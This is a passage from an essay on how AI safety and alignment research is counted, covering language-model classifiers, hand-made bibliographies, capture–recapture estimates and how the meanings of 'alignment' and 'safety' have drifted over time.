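A model's precision and recall can change from year to year even if the prompt stays the same. An abstract from 2019 about learning rewards from human behaviour might never mention alignment, while one from 2026 on the same subject probably would. The model is given only the title and abstract, so its classification depends on how authors describe their work. If more of them add a sentence about safety because the subject has become fashionable, the count will rise even if the research doesn't change.

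Silva ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which lets them give different answers to the same question, and doesn't report repeating the run with the same model. This randomness probably has little effect on a total of 2,182, but it could matter for a subfield with three papers.

The tracker counts only accepted papers, so its safety share could have gone up because researchers submitted more safety papers or because reviewers became keener on them. Overall acceptance rates at its three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%, but that doesn't show whether safety papers were accepted more or less often than others. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so someone could run the same prompt on them to find out.

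Much safety research appears outside the main conferences, so the tracker's creators see their count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the size of the field.

A language model can also look for safety papers outside any fixed set of conferences. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers, which Anthropic's model Claude found through searches and existing lists. The database's creator then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it had confidently classified as safety papers.

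The database now has close to 4,000 papers, including preprints that no conference accepted. It doesn't count AI papers overall, so it can't show what share of them are about safety. Its creator also warns that it favours work connected to the original 350 papers and probably misses more papers from 2020 and 2021 than from later years, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

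## Curated reading lists and bibliographies

People collected AI safety papers by hand long before language models could sort abstracts. Most of them wanted to show newcomers what to read or help donors choose an organisation to fund. Because bibliography entries are dated, anyone can also use them to count papers by year. These counts depend on how many papers came out each year and how hard the compilers searched. Like the database that Claude helped to build, a list provides a count of safety papers but not their share of a larger total.

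### Would the authors have written it anyway?

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collects research on the safety of transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It includes papers that were motivated by concern about such systems and that help make them safe. It leaves out papers that would probably have been written without that concern, which excludes most work on adversarial examples, the subject of the largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's count.

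A paper didn't have to mention transformative AI to be included, because some authors avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. A well-informed person can sometimes allow for this, but a classifier given only titles and abstracts can't. For instance, a forum post accompanying the 2021 paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* explained that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of safety research, noticed that the paper never used the term.

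Riedel and Deibel also required each work to have some content on safety, not just on making AI more capable, and to be written for researchers. They generally left out work on self-driving cars but included work on the foundations of decision theory. Their quality threshold was low enough to admit anything arXiv would accept. Blog posts had to be well known in the community, a standard they admit is subjective.

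The bibliography contains about 930 papers, chosen from more than 1,500. About 360 of them are articles, books, reports and preprints from 2016 to 2020 with a link to at least one of 17 organisations that work on AI safety, and coverage of this group was meant to be nearly complete. The other 570 or so are older papers, web pages or research from elsewhere, found through a much less systematic search.

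### Three counts of the same two years

Riedel and Deibel expected steady growth, but their main series fell by about a third between 2019 and 2020. The table shows their counts of technical safety research, which exclude governance and forecasting.

| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and reports from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers and reports from anyone | 92 | 82 | −11% |
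| The same, with blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The same database could support an argument that the field was shrinking or that it was growing fast. Subtracting the first row from the second shows that the number of papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32, although Riedel and Deibel did not search for those papers systematically.

They couldn't explain the fall. Most of it was in conference papers, which suggests the pandemic was the cause, but conference papers on governance and forecasting increased. Organisations may have been slow to report their newest papers, but that should have affected both kinds of research. Their dating rule should have raised the 2020 count, because it moved older preprints forward to the year of formal publication. Chance may be part of the explanation, since two yearly counts would differ by as much as 73 and 50 about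 one time in 25 even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. But the drop appeared at several organisations, including the four largest producers of technical work: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Riedel and Deibel decided to wait until someone understood the fall before analysing how each organisation's output had changed. They did compare total output, splitting the credit for joint papers equally, so a paper from two organisations counted as half a paper for each. Even those totals aren't a fair comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organisations, had stopped publishing most of its research, and its only formal papers from 2020 had first appeared as preprints years earlier. Another organisation, BERI, supported researchers without requiring them to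 acknowledge it in their papers. Riedel and Deibel call the drawbacks of measuring research by counting papers or citations "massive".

### Why most of the lists stopped

The database had no regular source of new entries. Riedel and Deibel suggested that a graduate student could spend a year maintaining and expanding it. A reader later asked under their post whether there would be another update, and nobody replied.

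Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, chose the material in *Introductory resources on AI safety research* (2017) to bring readers up to speed on the main ideas in long-term safety. Even an excellent list of this kind can be useless as a yearly count, since a beginner doesn't need every paper. She later replaced the 2017 list with a page called "AI safety resources", which other compilers were still using in 2022.

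Larks reviewed each year's research from 2016 to 2021 to help donors compare what organisations produced with what they spent. Each review ran from December to November, so a paper from December 2020 appears under 2021. Larks tried to cover only the most relevant work, and warned that this understated the output of CHAI, which published far more than one person could read. A review might cover all the research of a small organisation that published one report. Counting the papers in these reviews would therefore overstate small organisations' output relative to that of large ones.

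Rohin Shah started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018 and kept a spreadsheet of every paper in it. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) estimated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. The spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018, and he often left out good work on the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents because he found it hard to understand. His main source of academic papers was Arxiv Sanity, a website that recommends arXiv papers. By 2019 it had almost stopped working for him, so a fall in the number of papers he listed each year could have come from problems with the site.

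The newsletter also became more selective. In his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah explained that he now summarised fewer articles per issue even though more were coming out. He had developed firmer views about alignment and chose articles partly by how well they fitted those views. He expected other researchers to pick quite a different set. After a long break in 2022, he wrote in the newsletter that he had been busy and a bit tired of writing it. The latest episode of the audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is issue 173, from July 2022.

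A newer series has outlasted the others. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) referred to "the late Larks reviews" and organised the field by research agenda; advising donors was not its main aim. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), contains about 800 links. Its compilers went through arXiv papers on alignment, all posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for alignment research) and a year of Twitter. They weren't specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry. The review's website gives the number of papers for each agenda, such as 34 on testing for particular capabilities and 13 on testing whether systems can complete long tasks by themselves. These counts are useful for comparing agendas within one edition but less reliable for comparing editions, because the compilers can redraw the boundaries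 between agendas each year.

### A decline caused by an old list

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, combined several of these lists. They started with Riedel and Deibel's database and added arXiv papers from Krakovna's page, Larks's 2021 review and Shah's newsletter, and some they found themselves. This gave them 707 arXiv papers. They also downloaded 2,138 Alignment Forum posts.

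Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of forum posts in their dataset kept increasing, while the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019. They suspected a problem with their data, and their summary of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), calls the decline spurious. One of them explained in the comments that many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier and had not been updated.

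Some of the lists were newer than that. Larks's last review covered 2021, and the newsletter was still running. But Riedel and Deibel had searched much more widely than Larks or Shah, so the combined list had broad coverage up to 2020 and narrow coverage afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues widened this gap by adding new papers "very conservatively" to avoid irrelevant ones. Their series also inherited the unexplained fall in 2020 that had puzzled Riedel and Deibel.

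Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to find the missing papers. The best check would have been to compare the combined list with a source that covered every year equally well, such as the publication page of one large research group. If the list contained 90% of the group's alignment papers from 2018 but only 30% of those from 2021, that would confirm the explanation and show the size of the gap.

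### Can a classifier repair the curve?

Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 listed papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the listed ones cited. They converted each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers with SPECTER, the language model that ETO uses to recognise AI research. They then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

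The classifier's reported AUC is 0.75. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper. For example, if two alignment papers score 90% and 40%, and two cited papers score 60% and 10%, the alignment paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an alignment paper with a cited one, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

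An AUC of 0.75 means that the classifier ranked a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance. The task was hard, though, because alignment papers mostly cite work on similar subjects. Some of the cited papers may have been alignment research that the conservative compilers had left out, in which case the classifier was right to give them high scores. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, which is much easier than rejecting ordinary papers on AI.

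The next step was to score every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and keep those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers to the dataset, more than six times the original 707. With these papers included, the arXiv curve rose about as fast as the forum curve.

A score of 75% can overstate a paper's chance of being relevant, because it is based on training data in which about 30% of the papers were alignment papers. If only 3% of cs.AI papers were relevant and the others looked like the cited papers in the training data, a paper with a score of exactly 75% would have only about an 18% chance of being relevant. The true figure is probably higher because ordinary AI papers are easier to reject, as with ETO's classifier, and papers with higher scores are more likely to be relevant. But Kirchner and colleagues chose the cut-off by looking at how forum posts scored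 and skimming some of the papers. They give no precision or recall at 75% and don't show the curve for any other cut-off.

Changing the cut-off would change the total. It would have less effect on the shape of the curve if scores were distributed similarly every year, because a stricter cut-off would then remove a similar fraction of papers from each year. Most cs.AI papers scored close to 0% and a smaller group scored close to 100%, so a small change in the cut-off might not matter much. Plotting the curve at 60% and 90% as well would have taken a few minutes and shown how much the cut-off matters.

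The growth of cs.AI is a bigger problem. If the section grew from 3,000 to 9,000 papers a year and the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of them throughout, false positives would rise from 150 to 450 a year. The count would triple even if nobody had written an alignment paper. Dividing each year's accepted papers by all cs.AI papers from that year would have revealed this, but Kirchner and colleagues report only raw counts.

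Searching only one arXiv section creates further errors. Most alignment papers on arXiv are in cs.AI, according to the study, but its own primary category is computers and society. If authors became more likely to cross-list their papers in cs.AI, the curve would rise for that reason alone. The original lists also included papers from any section, while the later search covered only cs.AI, so the repaired series may still be missing more papers from recent years than from earlier ones, which would understate growth.

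Kirchner and colleagues were almost certainly right that the decline wasn't real. ETO's classifier and the conference counts both show growth through 2022, and the compilers had a simple explanation for the missing papers. The new curve is much weaker evidence of how fast alignment research grew.

### Research that never becomes a paper

The same study's lists contained about three forum posts for every arXiv paper, which suggests how much a count of papers leaves out. The ratio doesn't measure the forum's share of alignment research, because a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and some posts announce papers or later become papers. It also depends on the cut-off. If all 4,621 papers from the classifier were relevant, arXiv papers would outnumber forum posts by more than two to one.

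Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 arXiv papers and 372 full-length papers and reports that were not on arXiv. An arXiv count would therefore miss about a third of the full-length papers and reports in their collection, even if it included every relevant paper on arXiv.

The losses also vary by subfield. Kirchner and colleagues used the k-means algorithm to sort the forum posts and listed arXiv papers into five groups with similar text, then skimmed each group and named it. The last column of the table shows the total of the item counts for each group's five most prolific authors, divided by the size of the group. These figures are upper limits, because some items may have two of those authors and be counted twice.

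| Subfield | Items | More often published on | Five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum | up to 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | Alignment Forum | up to 25% |
| Tool alignment, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | up to 13% |
| Agent alignment, such as reinforcement learning | 567 | arXiv | up to 29% |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | up to 18% |

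An arXiv count would miss most of the work on alignment foundations, which tries to make basic concepts such as agency precise. It would capture a much larger share of the work on reinforcement learning, where the most prolific authors were robotics and machine-learning professors who had academic reasons to publish. The arXiv share of a subfield therefore partly reflects who works in it.

The algorithm may have grouped the items partly by where they appeared, because it used the abstracts of arXiv papers but usually had to use the first few paragraphs of forum posts, which tend to be more informal. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* lists this as a remaining bias. If style helped to define the groups, the difference between subfields would look larger than it is. The published group sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the forum posts and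 arXiv papers combined, and the study doesn't explain why.

Some research, including some of MIRI's, is unpublished. According to the same summary, researchers may also avoid documenting topics they consider dangerous to publicise.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

If two lists cover the same subject, their overlap can give a rough estimate of how many papers are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what fraction is marked. If 60% are marked, the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish in the lake.

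Write n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists, m for the number of papers on both and N for the unknown total. If the second list is a fair sample of all relevant papers, the fraction of it that also appears on the first list should be close to the fraction of all papers on the first list:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

and rearranging gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one list has 300 papers, another has 200, and they share 120. The estimated total number of relevant papers is 300 × 200 / 120 = 500. Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different papers, so about 120 relevant papers are on neither. The 95% interval for the total, from sampling error alone, is roughly 455 to 545.

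That interval assumes that being on one list makes a paper no more likely to be on the other. Copying breaks this assumption. Suppose the second compiler adds 100 papers from the first list. The second list now has 300 papers and the overlap is 220, so the estimate falls to 300 × 300 / 220, or about 409, although the number of relevant papers hasn't changed. Copying all 180 missing papers would lower the estimate to 300 × 380 / 300 = 380, the number of papers already known, which would suggest that the two lists together included every relevant paper.

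The lists borrowed heavily from one another. Krakovna referred readers to collections by CHAI, MIRI and two other organisations. Riedel and Deibel drew on Krakovna, Larks, Shah and the CHAI bibliography, and Kirchner and colleagues then used Riedel and Deibel's database along with newer material from three of those sources. A large overlap between any two of these lists would therefore be very weak evidence of high recall.

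The estimate can be too low even without copying, because two compilers will often notice the same famous papers. Suppose that 250 of 500 relevant papers are well known and 250 are obscure, and each compiler independently finds 80% of the well-known papers and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list would have 250 papers, and the two lists would share about 170. The estimate would be 250 × 250 / 170, or about 368, which is more than a quarter below the true total. If the compilers specialise in different subfields, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

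The method needs only one of the lists to be a random sample. Someone could take a random sample of arXiv papers, have readers pick out the relevant ones using Riedel and Deibel's rules, and count how many are already in the database. If the readers used a different definition, the second list would include papers that the first had excluded on purpose.

### Who the compilers know

A hand-made list should have high precision, because somebody has decided that each entry belongs there. Curators can also use information that isn't in an abstract, such as a forum post or a conversation with the authors. For a reader interested in research on catastrophic risk, and not in all work on robust image classifiers, a curated list is therefore the closest match to the intended definition. But none of these lists has a published measure of how often two people would agree on an entry. Riedel and Deibel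 expected mistakes in theirs and asked readers to report them.

Judging motives also favours authors the compilers know. The safety motive behind a reward learning paper is obvious when it comes from MIRI or CHAI, but the same paper from an unknown university group may look like ordinary robotics. Riedel and Deibel asked the 17 organisations for missing papers, and almost all replied. They could not ask every other AI researcher, so they left work from outside those organisations out of their main analysis. This was a sensible way to get consistent data for 2016 to 2020, but it would work badly now that most safety papers at the main conferences have no confirmed tie to such organisations.

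An abandoned list can still help test other methods. Riedel and Deibel provide several hundred papers, with their dates, that someone has already judged relevant. Running a keyword search on those papers would show what fraction the search finds and whether that fraction changed between 2016 and 2020. The fraction would probably overstate recall for the whole field, because researchers at safety organisations are more likely than others to describe their work as safety.

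## How "safety" and "alignment" changed meaning

Keyword searches, classifiers and language models rely mostly on the wording of titles and abstracts, and that wording has changed a lot. "Alignment" and "safety" cover different work than they did ten years ago, and some old problems have new names. Both changes are forms of keyword drift, which can make a field seem to grow suddenly in a year when nothing unusual happened.

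### "Alignment" as matching

Computing researchers long used "alignment" to mean matching the parts of one thing with the parts of another. They aligned DNA sequences, translated words, ontologies (formal vocabularies that describe a subject) and photographs of the same scene. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, cites work on matching words between languages from as early as 1996. An arXiv search for "alignment" would return *An Investigation of the Sampling-Based Alignment Method and Its Contributions* (2013), which is about the same task and is unrelated to AI safety.

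Searches for longer phrases can also match unrelated papers. Juric and colleagues searched for "alignment problem" to find papers on human values. *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021) uses "the alignment problem" to refer to making numerical representations of words from different years comparable. A full-text search for the phrase alone would count this paper.

The old sense is still in use. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) describes an "alignment step" that links technical terms to their translations, and reports errors such as matching "corpus" with "Récolte", the French for "harvesting". Adding a second keyword doesn't always separate the old sense from the new one. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) uses a program that matches words between languages to produce preference data for training a translation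 model. A search for both "alignment" and "preference" would find this paper, although its aim is better translation.

### From the right goals to preference training

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. The phrase came from research on how to stop future, highly capable systems from pursuing harmful goals, where "alignment" had been in use since at least 2014. Other academics and companies adopted it over the next few years. According to Kirchner and colleagues, "alignment problem" at first meant only the problem of pointing an AI in a particular direction, but by 2022 "AI alignment research" named a field that included governance.

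The meaning of "alignment" widened again when companies began to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained this way, described language models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, presents RLHF and training on instructions as the fundamental approaches to alignment, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that all the leading labs use RLHF. Translation researchers have also adopted this sense, as in the title *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024).

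Jha and colleagues distinguish three current meanings of "alignment". An aligned system may be one that reliably does what people ask, one that doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, or one that doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take over. These meanings can conflict. A paper on reducing hallucinations (a chatbot's false statements) is alignment research in the first sense, but someone worried about takeover might object to it because the research makes systems more competent without adding safeguards. The precision of a search for "alignment" therefore depends heavily on which meaning the person counting has in mind.

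Researchers also disagree about whether alignment is part of safety. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) treats it as a subfield of AI safety. A large survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), includes robustness and interpretability in alignment, although they are two of the biggest topics in most safety counts, and acknowledges that the boundaries are vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists safety as one of several preferences that developers align a model with, alongside helpfulness and fairness. The papers counted under one term are therefore not necessarily a subset of those counted under the other.

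### From safe exploration to jailbreaks

Engineers used "safety" to mean preventing accidents in factories, aircraft and cars long before AI researchers adopted the word. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2013 in response to what he saw as mistakes in machine ethics. By 2017 AI safety was mainly about the behaviour of intelligent agents, with superintelligence as a prominent theme.

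Much of the technical work of that period studied how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid dangerous errors, a problem called safe exploration. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the most distinctive words in the papers they collected up to 2023 included "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore", and they attribute this to the large number of papers on safe reinforcement learning.

Safety research then expanded to include chatbots' harmful answers, refusals and jailbreaks. Silva found that the share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share about attacking, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 18% to under 1%, and Silva writes that it "almost disappeared". But the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, so these percentages correspond to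 six papers on agent foundations in 2020 and about eight in 2025. The topic's share fell because the word "safety" came to cover so much other work.

Recent papers on AI safety can also draw on the older engineering sense of "safety". *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), a paper in Silva's corpus, uses the history of road safety to argue about what AI safety should include. Anyone who filters out road safety papers to clean up a search could easily remove it.

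### Four kinds of drift

These changes affect a count in four ways, two through precision and two through recall.

| What happens | Example | Error that changes | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old sense dominates the early results | "Alignment" in translation papers | Precision rises | Too low |
| A term widens | "Alignment" for routine preference training | Precision falls | Too high |
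| Authors give old work a new name | Reward learning described as alignment | Recall rises | Too high |
| New terms are missing from a fixed list | "Jailbreak" and a list from 2019 | Recall falls | Too low |

The second row is based on a fairly narrow definition of safety. If papers on routine preference training count as relevant, the wider use of "alignment" doesn't lower precision.

Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, came out in 2000, years before anyone wrote about "AI alignment". By 2022 Russell was among the most prolific authors in the group of papers that Kirchner and colleagues named "agent alignment", along with Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adopts the same grouping and lists reward learning and safe reinforcement learning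 as typical agent alignment topics. If new papers on these subjects now use the word "alignment" in their abstracts, a search will find more of them than it did ten years ago, even if the research is much the same.

People also apply the label to much older work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces concern about alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 wanted people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *You Are What You Eat* goes back further, to Alan Turing in 1948. Yet *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) states that for decades there was essentially no research on the subject. All three papers can be right, since a few people can worry about a problem without starting a research field. But adding Wiener and Turing by hand to a keyword count mixes two ways of deciding what is relevant.

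The fourth kind of drift is easy to find in the search lists. In 2021 Toner and Acharya searched for "scalable supervision" and "wireheading", while in 2025 Roytburg and Miller searched for "scalable oversight" and "reward hacking" to cover much the same problems. The newer list, which will soon be out of date too, also includes "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "sandbagging", none of which Toner and Acharya used.

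### How the errors combine

The number of flagged papers equals the number of relevant papers times recall, divided by precision. Its growth factor is therefore the growth factor of relevant papers times that of recall, divided by that of precision.

If relevant papers rise from 100 to 400 a year, and recall rises from 0.3 to 0.6 because more authors use the search terms, the search finds 30 relevant papers in the first year and 240 in the last. The total count also depends on how many irrelevant papers the search returns.

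| | First year | Last year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 100 | 400 | 4-fold |
| Relevant papers found | 30 | 240 | 8-fold |
| Flagged, if precision rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 150 | 480 | 3.2-fold |
| Flagged, if precision falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 60 | 960 | 16-fold |

In the first case, many early results are about something else, such as translation, and those papers become a smaller share of the total as the field grows. Precision rises 2.5-fold, so measured growth is 4 × 2 / 2.5, or 3.2-fold, which is close to the true figure only because two large errors nearly cancel. In the second case, the term spreads to much work outside the definition. Precision halves, so measured growth is 4 × 2 × 2, or 16-fold.

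Reading the flagged papers and removing the irrelevant ones would give 240 / 30, or 8-fold, in both cases. That is more accurate than 16-fold but much less accurate than 3.2-fold. Correcting precision but not recall can make an estimate less accurate, because it removes only one of two errors that had been offsetting each other.

The precision of a search for "alignment" probably rose as AI alignment grew and translation papers became a smaller share of the results, then fell once preference training became routine. Suppose relevant papers double from 100 to 200 and then to 400, while recall goes from 0.3 to 0.45 to 0.6 and precision from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.25. The search would flag 150 papers, then 180, then 960. The field grew at the same rate in both periods, but the count is almost flat in the first and rises more than fivefold in the second. Anyone using these counts to date the field would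 place its start in the second period and look for an event to explain it.

### Word counts on OpenAI's website

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) measures how often OpenAI used particular words in 424 articles on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The table gives the number of mentions in each full year from 2017.

| Year | "Alignment" | "Safe" or "safety" | "Policy" | "Ethics" |
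|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 16 | 143 | 0 |
| 2018 | 2 | 30 | 83 | 0 |
| 2019 | 5 | 121 | 27 | 2 |
| 2020 | 4 | 27 | 10 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| 2022 | 57 | 64 | 20 | 0 |
| 2023 | 37 | 384 | 92 | 1 |
| 2024 | 40 | 687 | 122 | 7 |

The word "policy" changed meaning most clearly. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, and most of the mentions from 2017 and 2018 were in phrases such as "policy gradient". By 2023 the word appeared in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". Someone who used the word to track OpenAI's interest in AI governance would conclude that it peaked in 2017. The same pattern appears in the company's research papers, which had more than 200 mentions of "policy" in both the earlier and the later period.

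The 2019 spike in "safety" came instead from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training agents to avoid hazards. OpenAI released it that year, and "safety gym environment" became a common phrase on the site. Safety Gym was real safety research, but repeated mentions of one product are a poor measure of how much research there was. Counting papers rather than mentions would mostly avoid this problem.

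Counts after 2022 also depend heavily on which word is counted. Between 2022 and 2024, mentions of "alignment" fell by 30% while mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose almost elevenfold. Wilfley and colleagues don't divide their totals by the number of articles or words published each year, so some of the rise in "safety" may reflect more material on the website, but that can't explain why the two words went in opposite directions. The rise came partly from phrases such as "safety risk" and "safety security committee", as the company used "safety" more for risk management and governance.

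Official categories can change too. OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment" but now lists it only under "Safety". A count of the site's 2023 alignment articles could therefore differ depending on whether it was made in 2023 or 2025.

One company's website is a poor guide to the whole field, and its language can differ from that of the company's papers. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word "ethics" in 17% of the 180 OpenAI papers they examined, but in only 4% of the web articles. Researchers who compared company web pages from one period with papers from another could mistake a change of audience for a change in research.

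### Different words for similar problems

Safety and ethics researchers often use different names for related work, which makes it hard to choose search terms that treat both groups equally. Roytburg and Miller's safety list has "AI auditing for safety", "interpretability" and "human feedback", while their ethics list has "algorithmic audit", "transparency" and "human-in-the-loop". Matches with these terms determined each paper's label, so replacing a few words in a paper could change its label.

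Silva compared the words the two groups use for harm. Safety abstracts mostly describe what a model does, with terms such as "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak". Ethics abstracts more often use "bias", "fairness", "groups" and "privacy". Only 9% of the safety papers used any ethics vocabulary.

The difference affects which papers a search finds. Silva identified several papers on how tools for removing toxic language from AI systems can harm people who speak African American English. These tools are a standard safety measure, but the papers described the harm in ethics terms. A search that uses terms from safety papers could find the papers that introduce such tools and miss those that report the harm. If more authors start to describe discrimination as a safety problem, as some would like, the safety count will rise even if research on discrimination does not increase.

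### Measuring a change of meaning

Linguists and computer scientists have developed ways to detect when a word's meaning shifts. Early studies used raw frequencies, like Wilfley and colleagues' table, but a frequency can rise without any change of meaning. Most later methods use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A researcher could train one set of embeddings on abstracts from 2013 and another on abstracts from 2026, then measure how far "alignment" had moved:

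distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u and v are the word's lists of numbers for the two years, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Two sets of word vectors trained separately have no common axes, so the researcher must first rotate one set to match the other. Specialists call this step alignment, so a search for AI alignment papers can return irrelevant papers on detecting changes of meaning. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) warns that forcing all the words to match can hide real changes. It also reports that the best systems in a 2020 competition correctly judged whether a word had changed meaning only about 70% of the time.

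The closest published evidence seems to concern other words in AI papers. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) dates a change in the meaning of "attention" to around the time of the first papers on the attention mechanism, now a central part of language models. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) found that "style" had moved closer to "semantic" two or three years before the highly cited papers that might seem to explain the shift. A famous event, such as the release of ChatGPT, may therefore be the wrong date for a change in the meaning of "safety" or "alignment".

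A single list of numbers per word blends all its senses. *Leveraging Contextual Embeddings for Detecting Diachronic Semantic Shift* (2019) describes a newer approach that produces a separate list for each use. Grouping those lists would show roughly what share of each year's "alignment" papers were about matching words or images, and so how much of the early count to discard. It would help less in sorting papers on preference training, because a paper on making a chatbot polite and a paper on preventing deception may use "alignment" in nearly the same way. Studying a word's meaning also can't find relevant papers that don't contain the word.

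Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* that research using word embeddings to trace changes in meaning lacked common terminology and shared practices. The methods have improved since then, but anyone using them for a bibliometric count would still need to read some abstracts to check that they worked.

### Ways to correct for drift

The most direct correction is to check a sample of flagged papers from every year. Reading 100 abstracts for each of ten years, at two minutes per abstract, would take about 33 hours, and the correction would still be rough. If precision fell from 0.5 to 0.25, as in the second case above, samples of 100 papers from before and after the fall would be consistent with a drop by a factor of anywhere from about 1.4 to 3. Samples of 400 would narrow that range to between about 1.6 and 2.4.

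Recall needs to be checked separately for each year, and existing tests don't do this. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on papers from 2020 onwards and reported one recall figure for the whole period. To check their language model, they labelled 40 papers each from ICML 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ACL 2025. Publishing separate results for each conference would have helped, but any difference between them could have been due to either the conference or the year.

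Another option is to use a different list of terms for each period, so that "wireheading" finds early papers and "jailbreak" finds recent ones. The count may jump when the list changes, but running both lists on a shared year and multiplying the growth factors removes the jump. For example, if the count doubles from 2015 to 2021 with the old list and triples from 2021 to 2025 with the new one, the combined growth is sixfold. This method assumes that each list's precision and recall stayed constant within its own period.

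A language model can apply the same written definition to papers from every year. Silva chose this approach because "alignment" may refer to images or to human values, and "bias" may be statistical or social. It should remove nearly all the translation papers, but it still confuses some meanings. Silva's model kept some papers that used "bias" in its statistical sense, which a human reviewer would have dropped.

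Counts can also drift under a fixed definition if the technology changes. Silva counts attacks on language models as safety research, but not attacks on image classifiers, so when researchers switch from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models, their new papers count as safety research. This rule probably accounts for some of the thirteenfold rise in Silva's safety share. Counting attacks on every kind of model would show how much.

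### Whose definition should stay fixed?

Some people would object to correcting for drift in meaning at all. If thousands of researchers now use "alignment" for preference training, then that is what alignment research has become, and a count that excludes their work doesn't describe the current field. On this view, keeping the 2016 meaning favours the people who coined the phrase over everyone who joined later.

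Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment mainly as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Each group would discard some of the other's papers as irrelevant. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) argues that "alignment" has no shared definition, and that anyone who makes it specific enough to measure has to decide whose preferences and values matter. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues for a wider meaning than the usual one of making models helpful, harmless and honest. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats the definition of "AI safety" as a question about which concept people ought to adopt, which a survey of current usage can't answer.

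The objection applies mainly to two of the four kinds of drift, terms that have widened and old work that has acquired a new name. Removing papers about matching French words to English ones doesn't take a side, because nobody thinks that work is a branch of AI safety. Adding "scalable oversight" to a list that already has "scalable supervision" doesn't take a side either.

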